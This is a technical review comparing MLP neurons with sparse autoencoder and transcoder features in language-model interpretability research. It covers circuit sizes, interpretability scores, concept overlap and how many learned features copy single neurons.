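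The way of counting units favours SAEs, because SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error, a vector with thousands of entries, as a single unit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that this is unfair to neurons and also reports scores without the errors. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that dropping the errors severely damaged the model's performance for layer-output SAEs but did much less harm for MLP and attention SAEs. In Llama, neurons kept up with SAE features even though the counting method favoured SAEs.

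The result also depends on the attribution method. Neurons caught up with SAE features only after a change of method that helped neurons more, so a method better suited to SAEs could put SAE features ahead again. Each language model was tested with SAEs from only one collection, and none of the tests included transcoders.

### Other sentences, other models

Sentence pairs are easy to write for grammar but not for most behaviour, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search without them, using zero as the comparison value for every unit. In this version, circuits made of neurons were considerably smaller than those made of any of the alternatives, including SAE features. This held whether they replaced the remaining units with their averages or with zero. The search still relied on knowing the right and the wrong verb, since m is the difference between the two.

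In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs. The neuron circuits were close in size to those built from SAE features, but not clearly smaller. Using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement through neurons in another model, Pythia-1B, and includes the attention step that Arora et al. leave running. Ten neurons at the subject process its number, one attention head carries the information to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there promote or oppose the matching verb form. This is only part of the mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The study makes it more believable that neurons are useful units for this task, but it doesn't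 repeat the comparison with SAEs.

Arora et al. and Luo et al. share an author, Jacob Steinhardt, so two of the main results in favour of neurons are not fully independent, which makes checks by other groups valuable. Li and Subramani (2026) ran the broadest check so far in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using MLP neurons in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks range from addition to school science questions, but don't include agreement. For each question, they kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of neurons, then looked for neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's questions.

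Removing a task's recurring neurons lowered accuracy on that task by an average of 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's recurring neurons did. The indirect-object task was an exception, since removing its neurons had no effect. But the recurring neurons made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical question, and most of the neurons that mattered differed from one question to the next.

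Ten per cent of a model's neurons is more than 20,000, and many of those are probably noise that would differ between questions. But noise can't fully explain the differences, because attention heads and whole MLPs recurred far more often than neurons at every circuit size, down to 1 per cent. A set of 200 neurons that works for sentences built on one template may therefore be very different from a set that works for sentences without a template.

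Li and Subramani also found that the circuit depends on the attribution method. For the same task, only 16 per cent of the neurons selected by either RelP or a version of integrated gradients were selected by both.

They repeated the main experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and got almost the same results as with neurons. Removing a task's own features reduced accuracy more than removing another task's features did, and the difference was 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neurons. The features recurred only slightly more often than the neurons did. This preliminary result supports the claim that neurons are as good as SAE features for circuits, but it also suggests that neither gives a stable description of how a model performs a task.

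### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits can also be informative by asking the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model presumably has to work out that Dallas is in Texas before answering "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used a type of transcoder to find such intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

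The automatic search kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the model's five most likely next words, apart from 12 neurons that the team excluded because they were active on everything. This left 257 neurons. From these, the team picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
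| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match the ones in Claude, which Arora and colleagues call striking because the model and the units both differ. The match is less surprising given that they knew the Claude groups when they sorted the neurons, and that 234 neurons were left over. Some of the labels are also generous. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description mainly about Houston, and the other's is about various places in Texas.

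Interventions are better evidence because they don't depend on descriptions. The team multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's answer for every group except "state", and the changes made sense. For instance, when the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

They then took the most influential "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, and scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind. In most of them, this alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the neuron seems to push the model from the intermediate result to the final one. This is a large and consistent effect for one unit out of more than 450,000. But all 50 questions ask for the capital of a US state, so we can't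 tell from them what else the neuron does. It could be just as important for the capitals of countries, or for text that has nothing to do with capitals.

### Small circuits of neurons with several meanings

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but those neurons may each have several meanings. A polysemantic neuron can be essential for agreement as long as its other meanings don't come up in the test sentences.

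The agreement circuit in Llama contains neurons like this. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds to plural English subjects at one end of its range and, less cleanly, to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "can" at the other. These meanings at least relate to grammar, but the description of a third neuron in the circuit is about the word "Times".

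Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when the model added numbers. They gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of 0.9 or more (or 0.1 or less, which is as good with the sign reversed). These results are unlikely to be due to chance in a large search, since the same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 gave AUCs between 0.4 and 0.6.

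The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Either the description is poor or the neuron responds to more than one thing, and either way the description doesn't suggest a role in addition. One of the neurons for sums ending in 7 is easier to interpret, because its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797.

Near-perfect separation in this kind of search can also mislead. In another case study, the model had to fill in a user's gender after a remark about, for example, lifting weights. Eight neurons separated the non-binary cases from the others almost perfectly, with AUCs below 0.05. Six of these are among the 12 neurons that the team excluded elsewhere because they are always active and seem to carry no task-specific information. Their contributions evidently differ between these prompts, but that doesn't make them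 neurons for gender.

### The case for learned features

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should learn as much as they can from neurons before training anything else. An SAE only approximates the model, leaving the rest in an error term that nobody can interpret, and its features can also be polysemantic. Each model needs its own SAE, and following how a circuit develops requires a new one for each stage of training. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no approximation error.

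Supporters of learned features can reply that an exact description isn't much use if it is too long to read. The *cross-layer transcoders* behind the Claude study are designed to keep descriptions short enough to read. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can represent an idea that the model builds up over several layers. In the neuron circuit for the Dallas question, "say a capital" is spread over four neurons in three layers, and people had to group them.

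The connections between neurons make this problem worse. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons for agreement and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. A person cannot follow a diagram with that many arrows, even though a list of 200 neurons may be short. Arora and colleagues agree that neuron circuits are still too large to interpret easily and that the automatic descriptions need to improve. They report that their follow-up work, *ADAG* (2026), automates much of the process.

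Learned features may also be easier to interpret individually. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found that randomly chosen SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet were more interpretable than randomly chosen MLP neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski find that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. If so, the two kinds of circuit may be more alike than their advocates assume.

The most useful experiment would trace the same behaviour in the same model with both neurons and cross-layer transcoders, using RelP for both. Arora et al. compared their Llama neurons only with published results from Claude. They report that the Anthropic researchers did compare their transcoders with neurons, but selected the neurons by how active they were rather than by their estimated effect on the answer. A highly active neuron may have little influence on the next word, so selecting neurons by effect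 would probably have given a stronger baseline.

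## Is a typical unit understandable? The evidence for SAE features

Luo and colleagues' single-neuron score for Llama 8B depends on at most 113 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, less than 1 per cent. To find out whether the rest are understandable too, researchers have to test units drawn at random. SAE features have usually done better than MLP neurons in these tests, and this is the strongest evidence in their favour.

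### How people and language models judge a unit

The simplest way to judge whether a unit is understandable is to read texts that activate it and decide whether they have anything in common. But people easily see patterns that aren't there, so a test with a right answer is more reliable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test, in which a judge sees five short texts and has to find the only one that doesn't activate the unit. The test highlights the active words in the other four texts and some random words in the intruder. A judge who guessed would be right 20 per cent of the time.

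Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs of a small model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder in 65 per cent of cases, and in 78 per cent when the activating texts came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the test were usually a little lower than the human scores but correlated with them at 0.85. This supports using language models as judges, the only practical option for thousands of units. The study did not include neurons.

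Most other studies score a written description of the unit:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the unit is active.
2. Show a language model some of the activating texts and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new texts, and ask it to predict where the unit is active.

The prediction in the last step can take several forms. In *simulation*, the judge estimates the unit's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that need less computation. In *detection*, the judge predicts which whole texts activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, it is given texts with some words highlighted and predicts whether the unit is active on those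 words. With equal numbers of activating and other texts, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on both tests.

The tests can disagree sharply. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The description fits the highlighted words, but it is too vague to identify texts where the feature is active, since such verbs occur in almost all texts.

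Paulo and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement by having people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the activating texts. The automatic scores tracked these ratings, but only loosely, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Results also depend on which texts the describing model is given. Given only the texts that activated one feature most strongly, it described the feature as being about buffers that separate or protect things. Given texts from the full range of activations, it added words like "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The feature responded at least partly to a string of letters, although its strongest activations suggested a concept. For a feature about food, the wider sample produced a vaguer description, and the fuzzing score fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

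### A hundred features and a hundred neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known comparison of random units is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024). The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and compared the SAE features with MLP neurons from earlier layers. They first inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

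They then drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, describe each unit and predict its activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher on average.

A second test measured *specificity*, meaning how reliably the concept in the description is present when the unit is active. Claude 3 Opus rated activating texts on this scale:

| Rating | Relation between the description and the text |
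|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

The random features were again significantly better than the random neurons, which this time came from the layer just before the SAE.

A unit's specificity rating is lower if the unit is active on the wrong texts, but not if it is inactive on the right ones. If a feature is active on half of all texts about baseball and on nothing else, every one of its activations should be rated 3, but its AUC as a baseball detector is only 0.75 because it misses the other half. Many SAE features could therefore be very specific and still score lower than neurons in a 1-D probe.

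Anthropic's team say they found it hard to measure how often features miss their concept. They did check a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, so it was much less tied to English than the "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues examined. But the team had chosen the bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, so this result is weak evidence about typical features.

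The team also checked whether the SAE features were just copies of neurons in earlier layers, which was possible because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of all earlier MLPs. They took a random subset of features from their smallest SAE, which has about a million, and computed each feature's correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. For some of the features, the team also compared the texts that activated the feature with those that activated its best-matching neuron, and saw almost no resemblance in meaning.

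Most features in this SAE are therefore not copies of neurons, but some neurons could still detect the same concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, and a neuron is active on all of those tokens and also on 11 other things that are equally common. The correlation between them is only 0.29. Yet the neuron detects the feature's concept in ordinary text with an AUC above 0.99, because it is inactive on almost 99 per cent of the tokens without the concept. Such a neuron would do very well in a 1-D probe but be very hard to describe.

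### The same test on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Anthropic comparison because the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet aren't public. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar one on open models, with Llama 3.1 70B as both the describing model and the judge. SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. Neurons scored better when the team treated all but the most active ones on each token as inactive, but still significantly lower than the features.

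The neurons and the SAE came from different points in the model, but this is less of a problem for this result than for most. SAEs on the residual stream scored only slightly higher than SAEs on MLP outputs, which consist only of the neurons' contributions, so the SAE's location is unlikely to explain most of its lead.

Typical SAE features have modest scores. In Gemma 2 9B, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, only about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both, and an SAE with random weights scored about 0.55. Part of the shortfall may come from the descriptions, but SAE features can be more interpretable than neurons without a typical feature standing for one clear concept.

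In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that transcoder features are easier to interpret than the features of SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs. The transcoders and SAEs had the same number of features, with 32 active on each token. The transcoders below also have a *skip connection*, a linear map that runs alongside the features and makes part of the prediction.

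| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 75% | 86% | 70% | 81% |
| Pythia-410M | 78% | 90% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77% | 86% | 72% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81% | 85% | 76% | 80% |

A transcoder without the skip connection scored nearly as well in Pythia-160M (85 per cent on fuzzing), so most of the improvement seems to come from predicting the MLP output from the MLP input instead of from itself. Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at lower activations than descriptions of SAE features did.

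On sparse probing, however, Paulo and colleagues found that the two kinds of dictionary performed about equally well, with transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. Two sets of units can thus detect labelled concepts about equally well even when they differ by around 10 percentage points in how well a language model can describe them.

### How much the activations for different concepts overlap

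A typical unit can also be tested without descriptions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each unit's values differ between labelled concepts and averaged the result over all units. Its base-model "neurons" are layer-output coordinates, so the study does not test MLP neurons. It covers Gemma-2-2B and a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with public SAEs for both.

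For the first measure, the team listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept, then computed what share of all the listed units appeared on every list. With four parts of speech as the concepts, the share was about 38 per cent for the coordinates of Gemma's layer output and 18 per cent for an SAE with 16,000 features. But a unit can be on every list and still distinguish the concepts. One layer-output coordinate has values of roughly 120 to 240 on all four topics in a set of news articles, so its average is high for every topic even if its values differ between topics.

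The second measure avoids this problem by comparing the full distributions. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's values on texts with concept i, and let M be the average of the distributions for all k concepts. The unit's score is

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit behaves identically on all concepts, M is the same as each fᵢ, and D is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, D is 1. For an intermediate case, take two concepts and a unit that is either high or low. If it is high on 70 per cent of the texts with one concept and 30 per cent of the texts with the other, D is about 0.34. With 84 and 16 per cent, it is about 0.60.

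| Concepts | Gemma, layer-output coordinates | Gemma, SAE with 16,000 features | Gemma, SAE with 65,000 features | Llama, layer-output coordinates | Llama, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| News topics (4) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Encyclopaedia categories (14) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
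| Types of name (7) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The SAE features score highest everywhere, but one scoring rule makes their lead hard to interpret. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. This is sensible for a feature active on thousands of sports articles and nothing else, but a feature active on just one article in the whole dataset also gets a 1, whatever it responds to. Layer-output coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so the rule doesn't raise their scores. The team exclude rarely active features from a later experiment, but they describe no such filter for these scores.

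The rule could also help explain why larger and sparser SAEs scored higher, since they tend to have more features that are active on very few texts. The score for parts of speech was 0.54 for a 16,000-feature SAE with 116 features active at a time, and 0.43 for one of the same size with 285 active. The difference may reflect better separation, but the study's results don't rule out that rare features account for much of it.

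In the later experiment, the team tried to erase one concept at a time from the last layer's output. Their method weakens an activation more if its value is typical only of the target concept. When applied to Gemma's layer-output coordinates, it lowered the accuracy of identifying the target news topic by 36 percentage points and that of the other topics by 1 point on average. Accuracy fell by 62 points for the target topic and 2 points on average for the others when the method was applied to the SAE with 65,000 features, 93 of them active at a time.

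In nearly all comparisons, the gap between the target and the other concepts was wider with SAE features than with coordinates, which Fereidouni and colleagues interpret as more precise control. But the gap was wider mostly because the features removed more of the target. On four of the five datasets, the other concepts also lost more accuracy with these SAE features than with coordinates. Comparing the two methods when they remove the same amount of the target would show more clearly which is more precise.

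The advantage also depended on weakening activations selectively. When the team set the most active units to zero instead, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, zeroing SAE features removed the target concept and all the others equally.

### Better descriptions, rare features and neurons with two signs

The comparisons with MLP neurons in Claude and in open models don't have the problems of the overlap scores, but the size of the difference between features and neurons depends on several choices that can put neurons at a disadvantage.

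A neuron may get a low score because its description is bad. In 2024 Transluce released descriptions of all the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a language model it had trained for the task. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes several competing explanations for a unit, writes prompts to test them, and revises them. This gave better descriptions than a single attempt, both in Gemma 2 models and for MLP neurons in models trained to have mostly zero weights. Better descriptions could raise the scores of SAE features as much as those of neurons, though, so they won't necessarily narrow the gap.

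They would narrow it if the usual procedure puts neurons in particular at a disadvantage, and there is some reason to think it does. Paulo and colleagues told the describing model to keep its answer short and not to list possible interpretations. But the right description of a neuron that responds to two clear things is a list, so the instruction tends to lower such neurons' scores. A longer description would not make them less polysemantic, though.

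Splitting gated neurons by sign could also narrow the gap. One neuron in the agreement circuit of Arora and colleagues responds to plural English subjects with one sign and to forms of "can" with the other. It is polysemantic as a single unit, but each sign has one fairly clear meaning. An SAE feature has only one sign, so counting a neuron as two units makes the comparison more even.

Shabalin and Piotrowski split neurons in this way in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They tested how well the texts that activate one unit can be distinguished from those that activate another. On the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole activation range, scores fell for both, but noticeably further for neurons. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several groups, each with a coherent theme.

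A description that fits only a neuron's strongest activations is useful for explaining those activations but unreliable for moderate ones. How much this matters depends on how much the weaker activations affect the model. Each neuron's contribution to the MLP output is proportional to its activation, so its strongest activations have the largest effect. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and many small contributions can add up. SAE features also become less clear at lower activations, so the difference between them and neurons is one of degree.

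Sampling features at random may favour SAEs. Smith and colleagues point out that the average score gives a feature active on one token in a million the same weight as one active on every tenth token. They imagine an SAE in which most features stand for specific two-word phrases and a few incomprehensible ones do the rest of the reconstruction. Its average score would be high, but most of the features active on an ordinary sentence would be incomprehensible.

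Suppose, for example, that 90 features are clear and each is active on 0.1 per cent of tokens, while 10 are unclear and each is active on 10 per cent. A randomly chosen feature has a 90 per cent chance of being clear. But a random token has, on average, 0.09 clear features and 1 unclear feature active, so clear features account for only about 8 per cent of activations.

Real SAEs are less extreme, but Smith and colleagues found that features were less interpretable the more often they were active, in SAEs at every level of sparsity they tried. They therefore prefer to weight each feature's score by how often it is active. This weighting should lower the average for SAE features. It would probably change the average for neurons less, because gated neurons are almost never exactly zero, so without a threshold nearly all of them would count as active on nearly every token. The comparison in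 Claude sampled units uniformly, so it doesn't show how large the features' lead would be with this weighting.

### How both findings can be true

Neurons can match concepts better than SAE features do when researchers search for the best unit, even if a neuron drawn at random is less likely to have a clear meaning. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, an SAE has 1,000 features, and researchers have labelled texts for ten concepts. Each concept has its own neuron, which is active on 90 per cent of the texts with that concept and on none of the others. The remaining 90 neurons each respond to several unrelated things. In the SAE, 800 features have one clear meaning, but the tested concepts are split among narrower features, and the best feature for each concept is active on only half of its texts.

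| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best unit for each tested concept | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a random unit has one clear meaning | 10% | 80% |

A study like that of Luo and colleagues would rank the neurons first, while one like Anthropic's would rank the SAE first, and both would be correct. In a real model, even the winning neurons may not have a clear meaning. The neuron with 12 meanings would score well on any one of them as long as the other 11 were rare in the test data. Shabalin and Piotrowski's bigram results suggest that this happens, because the neurons they selected were nearly always most active on something else.

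When the goal is to find a known concept, the relevant test is the search for the best unit. A company that wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples can use one good neuron even if the other neurons in the layer are incomprehensible. The results in Llama suggest that the company should look among MLP neurons before SAE features. It would still need to test the chosen neuron on ordinary traffic, where the neuron's other meanings may come up. If it doesn't need a single unit, a dense probe will usually be more accurate than a neuron or an SAE feature.

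The clarity of typical units matters more for discovering unknown concepts, because nobody has labels to help find the best unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives an example of such a discovery. While looking at features that were active on computer code, the team noticed one that responded to a misspelt variable name. It was inactive on misspelt words in ordinary English, but active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on division by zero. When the team forced it to a high value, the model reported an error in code that had none. They concluded that the feature represents many kinds of errors in code, a category they had not defined in advance.

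Someone exploring neurons in the same way would more often end up with a unit that has no single explanation. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues describes SAEs as an imperfect tool for a first look at a model, much like clustering algorithms. Once that first look has suggested a hypothesis, the commenter expects a method that uses labels to give better results. The commenter also questions whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that take less effort, such as studying only what the model writes. Ratings of randomly chosen units can't settle this, because they compare SAE features with neurons and not with other ways of finding out what a model does.

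To trace a computation, researchers have to understand the units with the largest effect on an answer, which are neither a random sample nor the best detectors of a chosen concept. Arora and colleagues' explanation of their Dallas circuit did not include most of its influential neurons, and some of these may be understandable only from their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found SAE features like this, including one that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. A rating based only on activating texts would count such a neuron or feature as unclear.

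## How much of a learned dictionary consists of single neurons

Many learned features are close copies of single neurons, although the comparisons so far have treated the two as alternatives. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these copies account for more than half of all feature activity in the later layers of several public transcoders. This could help explain why circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from learned features.

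### When a feature counts as a copy

Like an SAE feature, a transcoder feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. In a gated neuron, the down-projection column vᵢ serves as the decoder, and wᵢ+uᵢ and wᵢ−uᵢ serve as the encoders, one for each sign.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both have a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such a match can't be an accident, because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But a match can be loose, because at a similarity of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

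Neuron features also tend to be active when their neurons are. The team took 238 features in Gemma 3 4B whose decoders closely matched a neuron's, and used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature was active. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher when the encoders also had a similarity above 0.7, but only about 0.66 when that similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7. A matching decoder is therefore not enough to show that a feature is active when its neuron is.

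Neuron features are also active less often than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of the same model, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, where a neuron counted as active if it was among the 32 strongest in the layer.

### Few features, much of the activity

These are the shares of neuron features two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with a threshold of 0.6:

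| Language model | Share of the transcoder's features | Share of feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The second column counts how often features are active, regardless of how strongly. It is much higher than the first because neuron features are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. The first column rises with model size partly because the number of neurons per layer triples, while all four transcoders have 262,000 features. In the 27B model, about 97,000 features each match one of the 21,504 neurons. That is more than two features per unit, even if each neuron counts as two units, one per sign.

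The results look less striking with a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers. Neuron features then account for more than half of the activity in 7 of 13 transcoders, but only 14 per cent in the transcoder for the smallest Qwen model. Their share is close to zero in the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B.

In each of these transcoders, most features are not copies of single neurons, which fits what Anthropic's team found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of a dictionary that consists of single neurons therefore depends heavily on whether one counts features or measures their activity.

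### What the other features contribute

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that neuron features are the only part of a transcoder that consistently reflects the MLP, and they give three kinds of evidence.

The Jacobian of an MLP is a matrix that describes how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. A transcoder's Jacobian has one term for each active feature. If the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP, the two matrices should be similar. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. It was still about 0.3 when the transcoder's Jacobian included only the terms for neuron features, but about 0.05 when it included only the terms for the other features.

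This measure somewhat favours features that copy single neurons, because the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. But a feature that accurately combined several neurons should also improve the match, and the other features improved it by almost nothing.

**Stability.** The team trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting weights (two *seeds*). A feature *recurs* if the other run contains a feature with a similarity above 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder. These are the counts for transcoders that keep the 64 largest features on each token:

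| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times as large thus contains only about twice as many recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the 22,000 recurring features in the largest dictionary are close in number to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. But fewer than half of those features are neuron features, so the similarity is partly a coincidence.

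In the same kind of transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions. The encoders of the other features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, so they kept much of their random initialization.

How many of the learned encoders match single neurons depends heavily on where training starts. When the team started the encoders at neuron directions, the share with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Very different dictionaries can therefore approximate the same MLP about equally well.

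Not all of these findings hold for JumpReLU, another common design, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and is zero below it. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 recurring features were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. Most of the active features in this design also moved far from their starting directions. The Jacobian results, however, come only from JumpReLU transcoders. No design has passed all three tests, and most of the public transcoders in the study use JumpReLU.

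One of the paper's case studies also suggests that the other features are not just noise. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from about 94 to 24 per cent. In a public transcoder, 87 features write to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 closely match neurons and 24 do not. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 per cent, while removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2 per cent. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts. But removing the 24 along with the 63 reduced accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone.

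### Recurrence in SAEs, and what it proves

To see whether SAEs also copy neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two on the MLP output of layer 22 in Gemma 3 4B, again with different seeds. An SAE's input and output are the same vector, so they compared both its encoder and its decoder with the neurons' columns vᵢ. They also lowered the threshold to 0.5, and 4.39 per cent of the features then matched a neuron. These features covered 19.2 per cent of the active tokens.

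| SAE features | Approximate number | Share that recur | Approximate number that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a neuron | 11,500 | 83.4% | 9,600 |
| Do not match a neuron | 250,600 | 1.20% | 3,000 |

So about three-quarters of the recurring features match a neuron. A feature that recurs across runs is unlikely to be an accident of the random starting weights, but it may still stand for several concepts, because two runs can copy the same polysemantic neuron.

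A feature can also recur because both runs have the same training objective and data. For example, Neel Nanda reported in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) that about 60 per cent of the features in his SAE were active on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Almost all of these had the same encoder direction. A second SAE with a different seed had a similar group of features, and the average directions of the two groups had a similarity of 0.96. Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something real, but he could not find a meaning for it.

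A commenter suggested that these features were dying, an explanation Nanda found persuasive. Training would push a useless feature towards whatever direction makes it active least often, and the same data would produce the same direction each time.

A feature that fails to recur in another training run may still be correct. For example, some language models track how many characters they have written on the current line. One run might learn features for positions 20, 30 and 40, and another for 25, 35 and 45. Both sets would correctly describe the character count, but few of their features might match. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this a possible explanation for some unstable features. Another possible explanation is insufficient training, since the SAE features that matched neurons were typically active 14 times as often as the rest and so had far more chances to converge.

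### Why an earlier study found so few

Nanda's main result seems to contradict the claim that dictionaries consist largely of neurons. He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. Each feature's decoder has one weight per neuron, so the weights show how many neurons the feature involves. Excluding very rare features, he found that 3.9 per cent of features were each explained by a single neuron, 4.0 per cent by two to ten neurons, and 92.1 per cent were spread densely over many neurons.

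The two studies agree more closely than it appears from these numbers. Nanda counted a feature as a single neuron if that neuron had more than 35 per cent of the squared decoder weights and the next nine had less than 10 per cent. The first condition is equivalent to a cosine similarity above 0.59, which is close to Shabalin and Piotrowski's lower threshold. His 3.9 per cent is also close to their 4.39 per cent for an SAE in a much larger model. The later study's large numbers are for the share of activity that came from such features, which Nanda did not measure.

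The 92 per cent figure may overstate how spread out the features are. The 2,048 neurons feed into a residual stream of 512 coordinates, so three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space can't affect the model's output. The SAE had to reconstruct those dimensions too, and Nanda found that they took up a significant part of the decoder weights. He also could not rule out that the true features were much sparser and that training had added noise.

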